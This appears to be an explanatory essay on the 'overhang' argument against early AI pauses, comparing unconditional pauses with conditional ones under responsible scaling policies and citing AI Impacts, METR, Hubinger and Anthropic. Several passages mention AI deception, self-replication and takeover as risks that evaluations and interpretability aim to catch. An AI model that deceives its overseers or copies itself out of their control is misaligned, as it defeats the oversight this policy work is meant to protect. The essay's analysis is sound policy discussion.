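# The overhang argument in the debate over responsible scaling policies and conditional pauses

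## What an overhang is and how the two kinds of pause differ

Developers train today's most capable AI systems by running a learning procedure over enormous quantities of data on thousands of specialised chips. As they have put more computing power, or compute, into training, the resulting systems have become more capable. People who fear that such systems will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them have proposed a pause, in which developers would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. The overhang argument is an objection to pausing, or at least to pausing early. An overhang is compute that developers could use for larger training runs but do not, so that capabilities could jump once they are free to use it.

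*Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives much the same definition and adds a unit. An overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, and its size is the number of powers of ten by which they could increase their training compute. Researchers also keep finding training methods that get more out of the same hardware. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of these methods that accumulates during a pause, as chips can, and that developers can apply all at once when the pause ends. Catch-up growth is the faster-than-normal progress that would follow as developers use what has accumulated.

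### An older sense of the term

The term "overhang" is older than the debate about pauses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in discussing how fast AI might "take off", or go from human-level ability to something far beyond. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser supposed that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove very hard to find. When somebody finds them, there is already plenty of cheap computing power to run them, and AIs could soon outnumber humans. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

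Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, treated hardware as one reason to expect a quick takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. A commenter there objected that any project on its way to human-level AI would probably have used up the available hardware already.

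In this older sense, hardware goes unused because a discovery is missing, whereas in the pause debate it goes unused because of a rule. Some people concluded from the older version that AI should advance as fast as possible, so that the best systems would always need a large share of the world's chips and no backlog could form. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes and rejects this reasoning in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* and mentions that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, adopted it in 2023.

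The two senses of "overhang" are still related. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its leading model of early 2023, on about 10,000 chips, and that the model could run on about eight. If that is roughly right, a developer that builds a larger training cluster after a pause can also run a great many copies of the resulting model.

### The argument in steps

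Applied to a pause, the argument runs as follows:

1. A pause stops developers from starting training runs above some size.
2. Meanwhile manufacturers go on making more and better chips, and researchers go on improving training methods.
3. The pause ends, and ends abruptly.
4. Developers use the accumulated room at once, and largely catch up with where they would have been.
5. Society meets a sudden jump in capabilities in place of a series of smaller steps, and the jump is more dangerous than the steps would have been.

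Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, covers nearly all of this in one item of a long list of ways a pause could do harm. He adds that the world would have missed its chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them.

Much of the argument depends on the third and fourth steps. AI Impacts holds that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if the cap suddenly ends (or developers suddenly find a way around it) and progress can largely return to its old path. A cap could plausibly end suddenly if the policy lapsed on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government dropped it on seeing a foreign rival pull ahead. But a government could also raise the cap gradually, which would avoid a sudden release. And if a cap holds indefinitely and nobody can evade it, the overhang does no harm.

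AI Impacts contrasts two simplified pictures of how developers might catch up after a pause. In one, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the only effect of a one-year pause is to delay everything by a year. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. There are reasons to doubt that developers would catch up fully. A team does better at a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size the year before. New models also help produce further progress by earning revenue, attracting investment and talent, and assisting with research, and a pause interrupts all of that.

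### A toy example: a two-year pause

Suppose that all large training runs stop for two years. Simple arithmetic shows that how large the first run afterwards can be, compared with the last one before, depends heavily on what the pause covers.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Assumed growth per year | Largest first run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All the compute that developers could have used for training | 4 times | 4 × 4 = 16 times larger |
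| Only the computation that a given sum of money buys | 1.4 times | 1.4 × 1.4 = about 2 times larger |
| Nothing, because the supply and quality of chips are frozen too | none | the same size |

The fourfold rate has some basis. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is fourfold a year. The rate of 1.4 for price-performance, the computation a dollar buys, is an assumption for the example.

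The difference between the first two rows comes mostly from spending. Training compute has grown so fast partly because developers spend more each year, and it is unclear whether they would keep doing so during a pause. If investors lose interest when no new models appear, the outcome would be closer to the second row. But the chips that train models also serve customers, so a developer with a good business in existing models has a reason to keep buying them and could switch them to training the day the pause ends. The outcome would then be closer to the first row. Without any pause, developers would have covered the same factor of 16 in four doublings, with six months at each to see what the new systems could do. The second row allows only one doubling, the same increase that ordinary growth brings every six months.

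The third row shows a hardware-inclusive pause, which also stops or limits the making of advanced AI chips, so there is no jump from hardware. AI Impacts similarly argues that the overhang argument clearly does not apply to policies that raise the cost of compute. An algorithmic overhang could still form. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result each year (again, an invented figure), then after two years the same chips would do the work of four times as many. To prevent that, a pause would also have to restrain research, which is harder to police. Gan observes that outsiders can detect compute but struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research.

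A run 16 times larger does not recover all the lost time, either. Gan's paper, part of a 2026 literature on "pacing" (deliberately slowing AI progress through a temporary pause or milder limits), models a developer whose compute doubles every six months whether or not it is doing research. Because research has diminishing returns, four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the developer needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything. If it pauses for the first 12 months, it resumes at twice its original speed and, by Gan's formula, finishes at about month 23. Catch-up growth therefore recovers almost seven of the 12 months. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, but they show that a pause can leave a real overhang and still delay the end point.

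The same model bears on the fifth step. Gan first assumes that the danger of advancing depends only on how far the developer advances, not how fast. On that assumption, the early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the developer afterwards hurries through the later levels, where merely having such a system in the world is most dangerous. Gan says the overhang worry arises if danger grows more than in proportion to speed. AI Impacts suggests it might, because a month is worth more to safety researchers near the end, when they have powerful models to study and understand the problem better. The overhang argument therefore depends on the claim that speed itself adds danger, which does not follow from any fact about chips.

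### Unconditional and conditional pauses

An unconditional pause is a halt that starts now or at a fixed compute limit, regardless of what tests of the models show. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and if they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to work out shared safety protocols. The letter did set a standard for development after the pause, saying that powerful systems should be developed only once there is confidence that their risks will be manageable, but the start of the pause did not depend on any test.

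The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. It did not ask for limits on chip production, and it encouraged research on making existing systems more accurate and reliable. This is the situation the overhang argument describes, though little could accumulate in six months. At the rates in the toy example, the first run after the pause could be twice as large if all training compute kept growing, and about 1.2 times as large if only price-performance did.

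A conditional pause halts AI development only if tests show a specified level of danger, and it ends once specified safeguards are in place. If no model reaches that level, development never pauses. For instance, a developer might test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model has that ability and the developer cannot protect it well enough against theft, the developer stops building models of that kind until it has improved its security.

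Such a rule usually appears in a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, in which a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would stop deploying or scaling up its systems until those safeguards improve. This definition comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023 by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. It announced its new name on 4 December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*, so writings from that autumn credit the idea to ARC Evals. An RSP is voluntary and covers one company, but a government could also write a conditional pause into law and apply it to every company.

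Both kinds of pause can create an overhang. In the toy example, two years of halted training under an RSP would leave as much unused room as two years under a moratorium. But a conditional pause begins later, if at all, and until then developers keep using new chips and methods as they arrive. The 2023 essay *Aim for conditional pauses* gives this as a reason to prefer the conditional kind.

### The racing objection

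People who oppose a pause often also raise the racing objection, which is that a pause lets less careful developers or countries catch up or take the lead. Gan (2026) states in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program. In the paper's scenario, a country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. It takes longer than six months because the follower at first makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes.

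The overhang argument and the racing objection can each apply without the other. If the world had only one AI developer, nobody could overtake it during a pause, but chips and methods would still accumulate. If one country stopped for good while others carried on, no overhang would ever be released, but the racing objection would be very strong. AI Impacts treats the loss of a leading developer's head start as a separate drawback of capping compute, and Bostrom lists the movement of work to less scrupulous actors separately from the overhang. The two problems also have different remedies. Bringing more countries into a pause answers the racing objection, but unused hardware still accumulates in all of them. Freezing chip production in the pausing countries reduces their overhang but does nothing about a rival outside the pause.

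The arguments affect each other, which may be why so many writers conflate them. If two countries pause but keep installing chips, a country that later cheats has more compute to do it with. In Gan's scenario, the time the weaker country would need to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. Alarm at a foreign rival is also among the likelier reasons for a government to abandon a cap suddenly, as the overhang argument requires.

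## The overhang argument for pausing later

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, ran a week of debate about pausing AI. *AI pause will likely backfire*, by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, made the overhang argument at length. Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers build it, see how it fails and correct it. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, needs the same feedback loop. If each system is only modestly more capable than the last, researchers can repeat this many times, with help from well-tested AIs of the previous generation, but in a fast takeoff they may get only one attempt. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to fast takeoffs, but thinks they are unlikely by default because returns to training compute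 diminish fairly sharply.

Belrose thinks a pause could make a fast takeoff more likely because governments would probably not include hardware in it. Consumer electronics and scientific computing use the same chips as AI, which makes chip research politically hard to stop. She assumes that the computation a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause ended all at once, developers could immediately use the whole gain for training.

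These figures are for a very long pause of ten years. At the same rate, a six-month pause would leave developers with about 15 per cent more computation per dollar. Even the 16-fold jump after ten years equals only two years of ordinary growth at the fourfold annual rate in the toy example above. Increased spending could make the jump larger, and Belrose's argument depends more on the jump's suddenness than its size, because she holds that even mildly discontinuous progress is significantly riskier than smooth progress.

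Belrose argues that lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware that developers could legally use for training would still improve faster than if nobody had paused. This is true of any phase-out that ends with developers where they would have been without a pause. The objection would not apply to a cap that rose at the ordinary rate and never caught up.

None of this is an argument for pausing later. Belrose also expects a pause to confine alignment researchers to weak models and to push AI work into countries with looser rules. She opposes even an enforceable global pause, because she fears the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

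### From no pause to a later pause

The same week, the essay in favour of conditional pauses mentioned above took the argument from "do not pause" to "pause later". Its author, an anonymous researcher at an AI lab, weakly agreed with Belrose about overhangs and fast takeoff but thought these were mainly reasons against unconditional pauses.

The essay compares five policies and judges going as fast as possible to be the worst. Iterative deployment, in which developers release systems, watch for harm and then fix it, is better because people may notice some dangers before they become catastrophic. A conditional pause is better still. A temporary unconditional pause is clearly worse than a conditional one, and the author is unsure whether it is even better than iterative deployment. The fifth policy is a permanent halt that also covers chip design and research into new methods. The author thinks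 some versions of it might be the best policy, but almost nobody considers it realistic.

One condition the author suggests is a test of whether a system can copy itself and keep running without human help. If the system can complete 80 per cent of the necessary steps with 80 per cent reliability, its developer pauses until it can show that the associated risks will not arise.

The author uses the word "overhang" in two ways. In one place it means faster progress after a pause ends, which the author also counts among the main objections to conditional pauses. Elsewhere, the author attaches it to the first claimed advantage of waiting, that safety researchers get more time with powerful models if the pause begins when such models exist. These claims are separate. A later pause would give researchers stronger models to study even if no chips piled up, so the author's leading reason for waiting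 could hold even if the hardware argument failed completely. That reason depends instead on whether studying stronger models teaches researchers much more about controlling the dangerous ones.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), Paul Christiano, who had helped to shape responsible scaling policies (RSPs), considered a pause on large training runs in the West that did not restrict new computing hardware. He thought its effect on catastrophic risk was ambiguous, mainly because it would lead to faster catch-up growth later, when more hardware was available, and push development into laxer jurisdictions. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also stopped the production of some computing hardware would reduce risk significantly more than RSPs could. He wrote that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately, but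 he defended continued development because he thought the current level of risk was low enough, provided developers had a good plan for detecting and responding to increases in risk.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. Karnofsky worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His preferred pause would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the building of hardware for large training runs, and research into methods that could contribute much to either scaling or general capability. He feared that campaigners would ask for this and get a "partial pause", such as a temporary ban on large training runs that let chips and algorithms keep improving. The ban might then collapse because developers found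 a method it did not cover, or because people felt that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress afterwards could be much faster than if nobody had paused.

Karnofsky gave two examples of partial pauses. In the first, the US Congress bans training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, with broad public support and the implicit intention of keeping the ban until scientists can convincingly bound the risks. He considered this probably good, even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had no similar ban, and nothing slowed progress in hardware or algorithms. He hoped such a strong signal would lead to progress on enforcement and safeguards. In the second, a president imposes the pause through executive orders that the next party in power will probably overturn, and enforcement is spotty. He considered this bad, though he had little confidence in either judgement.

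Neither moratorium restricts hardware, so an overhang could build up under both. They differ mainly in how much public and legal support the ban has and in how it is likely to end. Karnofsky's own examples therefore suggest that the danger of an overhang is a much stronger argument against a weakly supported pause than against an early one.

Neither Christiano's nor Karnofsky's case for RSPs depends much on overhang. Christiano thought a global pause would be politically difficult and costly, and wanted an alternative. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree to stop under certain conditions, and that this broader consensus would lead to better regulation.

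### Does waiting avoid the overhang?

The anonymous researcher accepted that a conditional pause also builds up an overhang once it starts, but expected this to do less harm. The researcher's reasons were that a later pause would come when progress is slower, would be meant to last only while developers improve their safeguards, and would have wider support, making it easier to enforce on everyone who matters.

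The prediction of slower progress looks doubtful. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months and noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

Better methods would also accumulate during a later pause, whatever happened to chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate held through a two-year pause, the same chips could do the work of about 12 times as many by the end. Progress would probably slow, since researchers need compute to test new methods, but a ban only on large training runs would leave them plenty.

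Being temporary does little to protect conditional pauses from the overhang argument. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter was also temporary, lasting at least six months. A conditional pause lasts until the missing safeguards are in place, and Karnofsky thought that information security could take years to build up and that even decades might not be enough to prepare fully. A pause that long would create a large overhang.

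The rule for ending a pause may matter more than its length. In Karnofsky's ideal version, developers resume when it is clear how to go some distance further at negligible risk, and stop again before going beyond that. Developers could then use the accumulated compute only in steps, however much there was. But a government could attach the same rule to a pause that began tomorrow, so the rule is not a reason to pause later.

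Wider support is the best of the three replies, since a popular rule is less likely to end suddenly, but it is also the hardest to check. One reader who replied to Karnofsky cited surveys suggesting that the public would back a strongly enforced global pause, while another expected people to reject any pause long and thorough enough to dismantle companies like the chip designer Nvidia.

Another drawback of pausing early is that it doesn't extend the period when preparation is most useful. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this period the "critical window", when capabilities are close to the dangerous ones but not yet dangerous themselves. A six-month pause well before the window only delays progress. Society spends as long in the window as it would have anyway, or slightly less if developers are still catching up when they reach it. The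 further away the window is, the more time developers have to use up the overhang first.

By the same reasoning, the overhang from a conditional pause would cause a jump in capabilities from just above the level at which testers judged the models too dangerous to keep developing. felipecalerof does not make this comparison, and favours slowing down within the window because time is most valuable there. A later pause therefore gives more useful time than an early one, but ending it is more dangerous, so the case for waiting depends on safeguards being good enough to withstand the jump by the time it ends.

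### How much would developers catch up?

Most of this argument assumes that developers would quickly recover much of the lost ground. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote AI Impacts' post on the cruxes of the overhang argument, considers it "far too strong" to say that slowing AI would be bad for safety because of an overhang. Some of his cruxes are technical. One is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same amount of computation. Another is how much weaker a model trained with 10^28 arithmetic operations today would be than one trained with the same number a few years later. The larger these gaps are, the less developers can achieve with a stock of chips without the methods and experience they build up over time.

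Other cruxes are political, such as how often governments have suddenly reversed comparable restrictions, and whether companies could escape an American cap by moving. A third group concerns how much worse it would be for two years' worth of progress to arrive in one jump, after two years of none, than to be spread over those two years. Stein-Perlman leaves most of these questions open, but he advises anyone designing a cap to think about what follows it. He prefers safety tests of training runs, or a ceiling that rises gradually, to one that just expires.

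*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published later, separates two claims that critics of a pause tend to conflate. The first is that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it first appears, and the second is that it makes a pause worse than nothing. The second claim is true only if a side effect of the pause outweighs its main effect, which is delay. The essay argues for presuming that it doesn't until somebody has examined the details.

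The author thinks the details do not support the overhang argument. A pause would reduce investment in chips, chip factories, research and the tools for large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would have to rebuild all of these, some only after others were in place, so using up an overhang might take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. The author expects a sharp jump only if a pause holds back one input while everything else continues.

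Many people who worry about overhangs think that the most valuable safety research will happen in the last couple of years before superhuman AI. A pause would reduce the time researchers have in that period only if developers used up the overhang within months or perhaps a year, which the essay argues they could not do.

The assumption about demand is the weak point here. If developers kept buying chips to serve customers, as in the first row of the toy example, the situation would be closer to the one case where the author would expect a jump.

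AI Impacts looked for historical examples of such jumps in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and summarized its answer as "No." The search covered 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 performance curves, several hundred graphs in all. To count as a match, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause caused by something outside the technology, then rapid growth back to the old trend driven by improved inputs.

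The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even so, speeds did not quite regain the pre-war trend before progress stalled again. Optical cables fit the overhang pattern better, but their pause had an internal cause, because the next generation of cable needed three innovations at once. A commenter on the post suggested the US Navy, which built few ships under the interwar arms treaties and a great many in the Second World War, but the author found the tonnage figures too unreliable to use.

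AI Impacts also looked at technologies that governments had restricted. After the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, people drank less than they had before it began, which does not suggest a sudden drop in the price of alcohol. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs by 90 percent, to their 1960s level. If they believed in an overhang, they would assume that costs could have kept falling at the 1960s rate until today, and would expect them to fall about a millionfold.

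The post suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists accepted a temporary halt to recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the strict guidelines that replaced it a year later have never been fully relaxed. A ban also deters investors and talent and shrinks the market for the technology's inputs. Jet engines kept improving because record-breaking cars had never been a noticeable share of their market, whereas AI is a major market for the chips it uses. The author still considers a hardware overhang plausible, but expects AI progress after a pause to resume at its old rate or more slowly.

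The AI Impacts findings are good evidence that sudden and complete releases are uncommon. They are much weaker evidence about what happens after one, because there are so few cases, and in the clearest of them progress did leap ahead for a while. Someone who expects a court or a new president to strike down a pause overnight can accept all of these findings and still worry about such a leap.

### Slowing down without stopping

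In 2026 much of the discussion moved from pausing AI development to pacing it. Christiano had already suggested in 2023 that governments might limit how fast the training compute of leading models grows, to give society a more gradual transition. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have companies disclose how they use their compute, with independent auditors checking the figures, and then cap the share that goes into making AI more capable. In its example of a company today, such research takes 64 per cent of compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to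 use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

Larsen and Dean present the cap as a way to gain time and do not mention overhang when they explain its purpose, but the cap would still create an overhang. The chips would stay in use serving customers, and if the cap ended suddenly, the company in the example could increase its research compute about fourfold, from 15 to 64 per cent of the total. That factor stays roughly constant however long the cap lasts, because the cap is a share of a growing stock of chips. Under a complete halt to training, by contrast, the gap between the compute developers use and what they could use widens every year. Larsen and Dean do not make this comparison, which is an inference from their figures.

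In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warned that an international slowdown lasting years can produce "dry tinder", such as a mass of compute that nobody is using for capabilities, and that a very fast takeoff could follow when the agreement dissolves. In response, the group proposes, in a longer scenario, a mechanism it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It considers this less important for a US-only slowdown, which it expects to last about a year at most.

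felipecalerof builds the problem into the design. He would combine a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on the size of single training runs. A cap that rises over time lets some of the pressure out as it goes, and so does a tax, since companies become willing to pay more as the potential gains grow. He also gives a reason to keep an overhang small even if nobody ever lifts the restriction. As chips and methods improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more actors can do it and each has more to gain by cheating.

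The policy writer Anton Leicht also prefers slowing down to stopping. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position. The worse position he has in mind is mostly political, although his claim resembles the overhang argument. His earlier essay, *Press Play To Continue*, comes close to the racing objection. It argues that the present situation is unusually favourable, because several private companies lead the field and democracies control most of the supply chain, and that a domestic pause would let the industry regroup elsewhere on worse terms.

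Leicht does mention overhang in that essay, as a problem the world has so far avoided. He writes that developers made the necessary breakthroughs about as early as the hardware allowed, so there is "little to no" compute overhang and a shortage of chips still limits each advance. He uses the term in its older sense, meaning computing power that exists before the discovery needed to use it. A long halt to training would create an overhang by letting chips get ahead of the models, though Leicht does not make this point himself.

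His own plan combines limits on inputs such as compute, limits on how much progress developers may make in a given period, and "safety gates", which are standards that developers must meet before going further. A safety gate is a conditional pause, so it can also create an overhang if developers take a long time to meet the standards. The limit on progress would address the jump after a pause most directly, since it would still apply once developers had passed the gate.

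## What Anthropic, METR and Evan Hubinger wrote

Companies took up the idea of a conditional pause mainly through responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and people sometimes credit the designers of these policies with the overhang argument for pausing later. Three texts from 2023 explain the thinking behind RSPs: an essay by Anthropic (the company that makes the AI model Claude), METR's page on RSPs, and a post by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. None of them contains the word "overhang". Anthropic, METR and Hubinger gave other reasons for letting development continue, one of which is easy to mistake for the overhang argument.

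### Safety research at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* came out on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the open letter that called for a pause. It gives Anthropic's reason for building a technology it fears, which is that safety research depends on experiments, and many of them need "frontier" models, the most capable ones that exist.

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

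Anthropic's argument resembles the point about studying stronger models that *Aim for conditional pauses* filed under "overhang". It is mainly about who has access to the best models, not about when the world should stop, and it also doesn't depend on unused chips. Anthropic feared that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. Nobody would fall behind in a pause that bound every developer, so this is an objection only to unilateral pauses. The first of the four reasons also applies to a universal pause. If the worst problems arise only when AI is near human level, nobody can study them directly during a pause that begins well before then.

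Even so, much of Anthropic's planned research did not require frontier models. To study traits such as deception, it intended to train them deliberately into small models that were too weak to be dangerous, and it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. Its work on interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, had already had some success with small language models. Researchers would therefore have had plenty of work to do during an early pause, though they could not have done all the work that Anthropic thought would eventually be needed.

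In the essay, Anthropic pointed out that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so there was a lot of room for growth. It expected the compute used for the largest models to increase about a thousandfold in five years, roughly the fourfold annual rate of the toy example. Someone could have argued from these figures that a great deal of compute would build up during a pause, but Anthropic used them only to argue that rapid progress was likely. It added that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

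Anthropic also said it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an outside organisation evaluate the models' capabilities and safety. It accepted that these commitments might not be enough. In its "pessimistic" scenario, AI safety is essentially unsolvable, so people must not develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and warn others. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the world might halt AI progress while it concentrates on safety research.

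Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. This is a problem for any conditional pause, because the tests meant to trigger it could give reassuring results until it is too late to stop.

### An offer to two camps

Anthropic published its first RSP on 19 September 2023, and METR published its page on RSPs a week later. METR meant RSPs to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry about catastrophe and wanted to keep building to understand the threat. If the tests are accurate enough, both groups can expect development to stop if dangerous capabilities appear and to continue if the worries prove overblown, so they don't have to agree beforehand on how large the risk is.

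The argument depends heavily on that proviso. METR called the science of such tests very new and was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch dangers without constantly raising false alarms.

METR recognised that a pause could be long. If an AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to one that could, adequate safeguards might require major advances in basic science, which would take a long and unpredictable time. An RSP might then commit the developer to pause indefinitely, until the science had advanced enough. Such a pause could leave a very large overhang, but METR did not discuss what would happen when developers resumed. That omission would be strange if METR had favoured RSPs as a way of avoiding overhangs.

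METR's definition of "scaling" covers improvements in tools, prompting, fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and data, as well as larger training runs. A developer that stopped scaling in this sense would also stop much of its own work that builds up an algorithmic overhang, though METR did not present the definition as a way to limit overhang.

METR discussed the racing objection and suggested a clause to address it. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that the risks from others' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included.

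METR revised the page on 26 October 2023. Some readers had worried that people would think METR was presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate one that could be achieved globally and reliably. METR wrote in the revision that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that it does not intend RSPs to replace regulation, now or in the future. It also disowned the suggestion that a conditional pause is as good as a reliable global one, but it did not call for a global pause, and it added that views among its staff vary. Anyone who believed that overhangs make early pauses harmful would have had little reason to make the correction about pauses, because the overhang argument also applies to a global pause, unless that pause covers hardware too.

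### Writing the end of a pause into the rule

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, published in October 2023, Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP. He welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought it lacked a coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs.

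His plan relies on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation asks whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and Hubinger thought that careful engineers could already answer this reliably. A safety evaluation asks whether the model would in fact try, and nobody yet knew how to answer that. He described one way in which things could go well:

1. AI companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet set targets for safety, alignment and security.
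2. While models are fairly weak, companies rely mostly on capability evaluations. Their policies state openly that nobody knows what would prove a much stronger model safe.
3. Governments use the companies' system as the basis for binding regulation.
4. Researchers learn to understand the inner workings of models well enough to rule out hidden deception, and governments make this understanding a condition of further scaling.
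5. Companies whose models might be capable of taking over either meet the condition or remain blocked, which forces them to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

Hubinger gave several reasons for preferring responsible scaling policies to a general call for a pause. They are concrete, so companies and governments know what they are being asked to do. They produce early wins, and he cited research on American presidents suggesting that political success increases influence instead of using it up. He thought governments are good at dealing with the reckless remainder once 80 per cent of companies have committed. The risk is also visible, because the limits take effect only when a model has a capability that could lead to harm. Companies and governments will also give up possible future value more readily than value they already have.

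This last reason is the closest to an argument about timing, but it concerns how to get people to agree to a pause, whereas the overhang argument concerns what happens after one. It also stops applying once a model reaches the threshold, because the value the company must give up is then no longer in the future. In Hubinger's plan, regulation would by then have taken the decision away from the company. Without regulation, the company would itself have to decide whether to keep a promise that was easy to make when the sacrifice was far off.

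Hubinger's main argument is about how a pause should end. Someone could accept it entirely and still want the pause to begin at once, under an RSP with a threshold that existing models had already crossed. For people who want a permanent stop, he similarly suggested an RSP with conditions that are essentially impossible to meet. He sympathised with them but thought a full stop was not yet realistic.

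In his replies to readers, Hubinger mostly discussed whether tests could be trusted and when an open-ended pause would end, and did not mention overhang. One reader came closer to the subject by ranking a thorough pause above RSPs, and RSPs well above a weak pause. The thorough pause would ideally stop hardware progress first, then algorithmic progress, and only then model scaling. That order would prevent much of an overhang from forming.

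A reviewer who returned to Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 found it mostly reasonable but objected to what the title implied. The reviewer thought "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but that the same claim could be roughly right for RSPs imposed through regulation, perhaps international. Companies seemed unlikely to pause voluntarily until they had reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer also thought 80 per cent of companies were unlikely to adopt good RSPs if powerful AI came soon, and doubted that lasting regulation would follow even if they did. Hubinger replied that he had stressed regulation about as strongly as possible, since his plan required governments to step in. The reviewer agreed that he had stressed it, but still wanted the post to say directly that voluntary RSPs would probably not be enough.

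### The promise in 2026

Anthropic's first RSP made the promise of March 2023 specific. It defined AI Safety Levels, increasingly strict sets of safeguards for more capable models, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that this commitment always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help in the defence. The second version, of October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

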